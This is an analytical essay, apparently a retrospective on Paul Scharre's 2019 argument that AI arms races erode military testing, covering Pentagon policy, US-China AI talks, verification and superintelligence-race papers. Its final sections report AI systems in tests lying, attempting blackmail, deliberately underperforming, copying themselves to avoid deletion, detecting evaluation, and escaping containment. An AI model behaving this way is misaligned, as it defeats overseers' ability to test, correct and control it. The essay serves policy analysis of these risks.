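The Pentagon has found it easier to remove checks than to move faster. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network could still take 12 to 18 months. Yet the department had raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its ability to evaluate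 their models.

June's presidential memorandum repeated the demand for rapid deployment and also required AI to be reliable and controllable, but it didn't assign any office to ensure this. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office took on the work and then lost staff. The Pentagon had also missed the deadlines for all three bodies Congress had authorized: a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee. In the latest public accuracy figures for the Maven targeting system, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and nobody outside the program can say whether it has caught up.

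Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the two writers' main complaint is that skipping evaluation will slow adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust.

In the memorandum, Defense Secretary Hegseth cites a race as his reason for accepting more risk, whereas nobody in the histories of the V-22 and the F-35 named a rival as the reason for skipping tests. But the race is only his stated reason. He had cut the testing office eight months earlier to save money, and he might have wanted fewer rules even without a race.

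### Talk of an arms race

Scharre asked officials to tone down their rhetoric, because talk of an arms race encourages adversaries to cut corners on safety. His example was a 2018 remark by Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that "there might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." This was an odd example, since Griffin was denying that the race had begun, but Scharre objected that Griffin showed no awareness of the risks.

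By that standard the 2026 memorandum is much worse. Hegseth uses the word "race" five times and never uses the word "safety." He mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace, and takes its existence for granted. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins," which is similar to the Putin remark that opens Scharre's essay. She also quotes China's latest five-year plan, which calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Even the CSIS article in favor of better testing begins by calling AI "the new arms race."

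It is hard to know how much such words matter. Chinese planners probably pay more attention to budgets, chips and deployments than to speeches. But the memorandum is public, and it is an order as well as rhetoric. In the game described earlier, a state does better by rushing if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival is rushing. A signed instruction to field new models within a month should raise that estimate more than a careless remark at a conference.

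### Cooperation with rivals

Scharre wanted the United States to work with allies and adversaries to increase international funding for AI safety. He also wanted it to discuss with China and Russia whether some military uses of AI carried unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control. As Cold War precedents, he cited U.S. and Soviet limits on certain nuclear delivery systems that both countries considered destabilizing, and U.S. efforts to encourage other countries to guard against unauthorized use of their nuclear weapons. He named no treaty for the first, but the 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers fits his description. The United States withdrew from that treaty less than four months after the essay appeared. The second precedent is the closer parallel to AI testing, because Americans were also safer when a rival's nuclear weapons had better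 safeguards.

The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is the closest international equivalent to Scharre's testing proposal. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its signatories make a commitment, which is not legally binding, to test military AI rigorously throughout its life and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left it out.

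Presidents Biden and Xi took up that point in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI between the United States and China had already stopped by then. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last session to May 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of principles, but neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

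Talks between Washington and Beijing restarted soon afterward. Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited the White House in September, they set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, wherever the Chinese one uses "AI." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

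Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American side of the talks, said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is closer to what Scharre asked for than anything else in the talks. Sharing test methods may also be safer than sharing information about capabilities. In the formal models, states cut safety drastically when they learn they are nearly tied, whereas learning that a rival tests carefully gives a state reason to slow down.

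Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." If so, the principle now extends beyond nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's account, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how it will work. It is unclear what counts as "major" or how much a person must do to be "involved." The principle also wouldn't stop anyone from skipping tests, since a human can approve a strike on the advice of an untested system. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same week,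 while Xi called for cooperation on safety. It is also unclear whether the new dialogue had held its promised November session.

Lonergan classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting what either side may build. They include no enforcement or verification.

### Can anyone check a promise about software?

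Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which are large enough for satellites to count. A drone flown by software can look exactly like one flown by a person, and its owner can install new software an hour after the inspectors leave. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), examines the features that make military AI hard to control by agreement, so Scharre himself takes the difficulty seriously.

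Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, shows how such problems prevented a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating one in 1963, but seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The ban therefore needed inspections on the ground, which would also have given each side a chance to spy. The Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They ended up with a treaty that left out underground tests.

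The easiest part of AI to monitor is the computing power used to train large models, because data centers are big and use a lot of electricity. Daley considers an agreement under which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance. He expects a worse version of the old problem, in which better monitoring reveals more secrets and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. The agreement would also cover only the training of large models, so it would not show whether an army had tested the targeting software it built with them.

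How much verification a promise needs depends on the kind of race. If an accident would do little damage, the earlier game becomes Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma, and a promise that nobody can check is worth almost nothing. If the damage would be greater, a state wants to test if its rival does. Inspectors then only have to keep the estimated chance of the rival rushing below one third, rather than prove that it is complying.

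Words alone may not do even that. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in games of this type, a state that secretly plans to rush still wants its rival to test, because it would then get 4 instead of −1. It therefore has good reason to make the same promise as an honest state, so the promise needs evidence to back it up. A government could publish its testing rules, show that its testing office has enough staff, or report its own accidents through the new channel. None of this would require inspectors to look at a rival's code. But a cut of half or more in the Pentagon's testing staff is evidence against an American promise to test.

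## How was the essay received, and how did the argument develop?

### Translation and citations

In July 2019, Taiwan's defense ministry published a full Chinese translation of the Foreign Affairs essay in its journal of translated military articles. This shows that someone in a military with much to fear from a larger neighbor thought the essay worth reading, but not that anyone there acted on it.

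Direct replies to *Killer Apps* are hard to find. Critics have mostly argued with the idea of an AI race in general, or with people who want to win one. Some later writers on AI risk cite Scharre's newer work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists his 2021 article on the label "arms race". A 2026 paper on superintelligence, discussed below, cites a recent chapter of his to support the skeptical point that even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production.

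One reason may be that the main idea was already around. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) had warned that race rhetoric could encourage cutting corners on safety. CNAS itself had published *Technology Roulette* that year, in which Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, warned that militaries would lose control of some of what they built. A later paper can therefore closely resemble Scharre's essay without drawing on it. Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in military AI. The 101 works it cites include Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper and Heather Roff's 2019 article, but nothing by Scharre.

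### From armies to companies

Scharre wrote mainly about governments. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside treat military and corporate races together, because in both a careful competitor risks losing to a careless one. They argue that competitors neglect the harm to everyone else, which ranges from faulty products to human extinction.

In their military story, commanders fear a surprise attack too fast for people to answer, so they let AI systems retaliate automatically. They would prefer that all countries automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to do so. Then one system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began. More testing might prevent the false alarm, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to automate.

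Hendrycks and his co-authors also explain why sensible leaders might accept a terrible risk. In their example, automating weapons brings a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, which could lead to extinction, while holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may choose to automate.

The paper has better evidence about companies than Scharre's single sentence about self-driving cars. Boeing hurried out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and poor testing and pilot training led to two crashes that killed 346 people. This case has a named rival, unlike the histories of the V-22 and the F-35. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a gas tank that could explode in a rear collision. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal fits less well, because the plant's owner had cut maintenance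 and training as profits fell, which looks more like ordinary cost-cutting. All three are famous disasters, picked because they went wrong. They show that competition can contribute to an unsafe product, but not how often it does.

The paper's evidence about AI itself is mostly what people have said. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive announced that a race had begun. One of its executives wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later." Within weeks of the launch, the company's chatbot had threatened users.

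### When one company slows down

If a leading AI company delayed training its next model to spend more time on security, rivals that carried on would gain ground, and one of them might reach the same dangerous capability almost as soon. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect competition to push even companies that want to take more care into keeping pace. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same incentive problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the competitive disadvantage itself while the safety benefits go to society at large.

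Still, the delay might be worthwhile. The security measures the company took in that time could matter more than when a dangerous capability arrived, especially if its own model was the one most worth stealing.

Several companies would presumably gain more time by slowing down together, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. The objection has some merit, because companies could use a safety agreement to protect their profits. A government can avoid this problem by imposing one rule on all of them, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

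### Racing to superintelligence

Since 2019 much of the argument has moved to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Supporters of an American race to build it assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but conclude that racing would then be self-defeating.

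If winning the race would give one country a decisive military lead, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centers or chip factories first. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't. A system that could defeat every army would also be a catastrophe if it escaped its makers' control. The lead would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control them. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for public oversight.

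The paper models the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap these last two, but the argument in the text works only with them in this order.) If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Racing is better only when *p* is above eight ninths, about 89 percent. In the earlier game of testing and rushing, which is of the same type, a one-third chance was enough. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show that a false alarm is less likely to start a race when restraint is worth much more than racing.

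In a less comforting example from the same paper, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. They would hold back only if they put China's chance below 10 percent. But the example assumes that going first removes the Chinese threat, which the rest of the paper gives good reasons to doubt.

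Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, address scholars of international relations, who they say have written mostly about narrow AI. The racers are again the United States and China. They name three dangers: a country may lose the race, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They call loss of control new. It is new compared with the dangers of older arms races, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model already described an AI disaster caused by haste. They argue that a race would take time and money from alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

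They also return to Scharre's point about belief. In public, China does not clearly talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgment that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. But China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold. Public behavior is reasonable evidence that no all-out race exists, but it can't rule out a secret program, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders intend.

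The hacking tool Scharre describes could do enormous damage, but people would still be around to fix it. With superintelligence, people might not get a second chance. In theory this should make racing less attractive, because an accident would be worse for the winner too, but it will deter only officials who believe in the danger. Rendall and his co-authors expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government could then both exaggerate its rival's progress and underestimate the risk of its own.

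### What 272 experts thought

In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. One of the risks, "competitive dynamics," was that developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems, which is close to Scharre's claim.

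The experts rated the severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies carried on as before, and at about 7 percent with practical, cost-effective precautions. Few of the estimates for other risks fell as far. This may be because experts think racing is easier to restrain than, say, inequality, though Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate also has more room to fall.

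A catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. They also left the precautions vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The study shows that specialists take the race to the bottom seriously, but it can't show whether they are right.

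### Is losing worse than an accident?

Many people in defense think Scharre ranked the dangers wrongly. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, expressed the usual view in December 2020, after an AI system operated the sensors of a U-2 spy plane in flight. He said failing to use AI's full potential would give adversaries an advantage in making decisions. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum goes further and ranks the danger of delay above the danger of imperfect alignment.

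Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case in June 2024. He argued that whoever has superintelligence will dominate whoever doesn't, and that a dictatorship could use it to rule permanently. He also argued that racing could help with safety, writing in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver." The leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

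Another argument for developing AI quickly doesn't depend on winning the race. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House commissioned jointly with RAND, disagree about whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has human-level AI. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. If governments are nervous because they don't know who is ahead, it may be better to shorten that period.

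The best reply to Aschenbrenner, from Katzke and Futerman, is that a lead large enough to leave time for safety would also give the rival its strongest reason to attack. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Rendall and his co-authors add that the leader has to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* disputes the idea that speed brings victory. Drexler argues that systems that do well under controlled conditions often fail against an enemy, and that an advantage today may not last. Scharre similarly answers that a weapon may not bring victory if no red team has tested it.

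Losing is still harmful. A country under attack may be right to use a drone after two weeks of testing, because the alternative is no drone. The argument for speed is weaker when war is only a possibility, or when the damage from a failure would spread well beyond the battlefield.

### AI Now's objection

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, agree that talk of a race lowers safety standards. But they also blame speculation about "existential" risk, meaning risk to human survival. Most of the papers above treat that risk as the best reason to slow down.

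Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers still grade safety systems by how often they fail when they have to act. The lowest of the four standard levels allows a failure rate between 1 and 10 percent, and the highest allows no more than 0.01 percent. AI companies, by contrast, promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or saying what counts as one.

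Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism." "Red teaming," for example, used to mean staging a realistic attack on an organization's defenses, which is roughly what Scharre proposed in 2019. At AI companies it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. Such a general test can't show that a model is fit to choose targets, just as no single test can certify every kind of vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have used fear of China and vague talk of future dangers to get unproven models into military use.

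Their historical case also raises a problem for Scharre's argument. If Americans could set strict limits for reactors during the Cold War, an arms race doesn't have to lower safety standards. But the two superpowers weren't racing to build power stations, so the example only partly applies.

The complaint about testing is strong, and it doesn't depend on any view of superintelligence. Their attack on the idea of existential risk is weaker. Aschenbrenner uses that risk to argue for racing, but Katzke, Futerman and Rendall use it to argue against racing. In reply to a similar objection, Hendrycks and colleagues say that society can work on present and future dangers at once, as it does with different diseases. Calling the risk "speculative" was also fairer in April 2025 than it is now. *Sovereign Agents*, a CNAS report by Ben Hayum, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each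 disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

### Scharre in 2025 and 2026

Scharre has changed his emphasis too. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that what matters most in a military revolution is working out how to use a new technology, not "getting the technology first." That weakens a step in his 2019 argument, which relied on the first country to field a system gaining a huge advantage. If a country loses little by coming second, it has less reason to skip tests. He was more worried about an "arms race in speed," in which each side takes people out of decisions because the other side's machines are faster. He said he didn't know how anyone could limit the speed of war.

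In March 2026, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, Scharre wrote that the Pentagon's new strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and that assurance, the work of showing that a system can be trusted, "will need to catch up." This is surprising because the strategy lists testing among the things that slow the military down. Assurance that has to catch up is already late, whereas in 2019 he had wanted red teams to find the flaws before a system went into service.

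The change is smaller than it looks, because Scharre had long thought the Pentagon too slow in most respects. He rejects the idea that "policies or hand-wringing about ethics" hold back adoption, and blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. If he is right, cutting tests would do little to speed up adoption. He also has a practical reason for caution, since a weapon fielded early is no use if its own side doesn't trust it. In 2003 the Army's Patriot missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the second incident the military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

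Besides its imaginary hacking tool, the article describes a real cyberweapon, Russia's NotPetya worm, which spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. The Stuxnet worm had infected computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards, and it caused no collateral damage. NotPetya shows how far a careless cyberweapon can spread, but it wasn't AI, and Scharre doesn't claim that fear of a rival explains its lack of safeguards.

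Scharre also now warns that a capable AI system might secretly work against its user or developer to pursue its own goals. This change is harder to reconcile with his 2019 claim that nobody needed to fear a robot uprising. In tests, he writes, AI systems have lied, tried to blackmail users, deliberately performed poorly and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. He describes this "scheming" as a new kind of insider threat. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), he repeated that AI systems have schemed against their own users.

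An insider threat is still far short of an uprising. Militaries already know how to limit what an untrustworthy employee can access, and Scharre calls for new ways to evaluate and monitor AI systems rather than a halt. But in 2019 he mainly proposed better testing before deployment, and scheming makes such tests less reliable. Rendall and his co-authors report that advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. An extra six months of tests would help much less with such a system unless the testers could also keep monitoring it after deployment.
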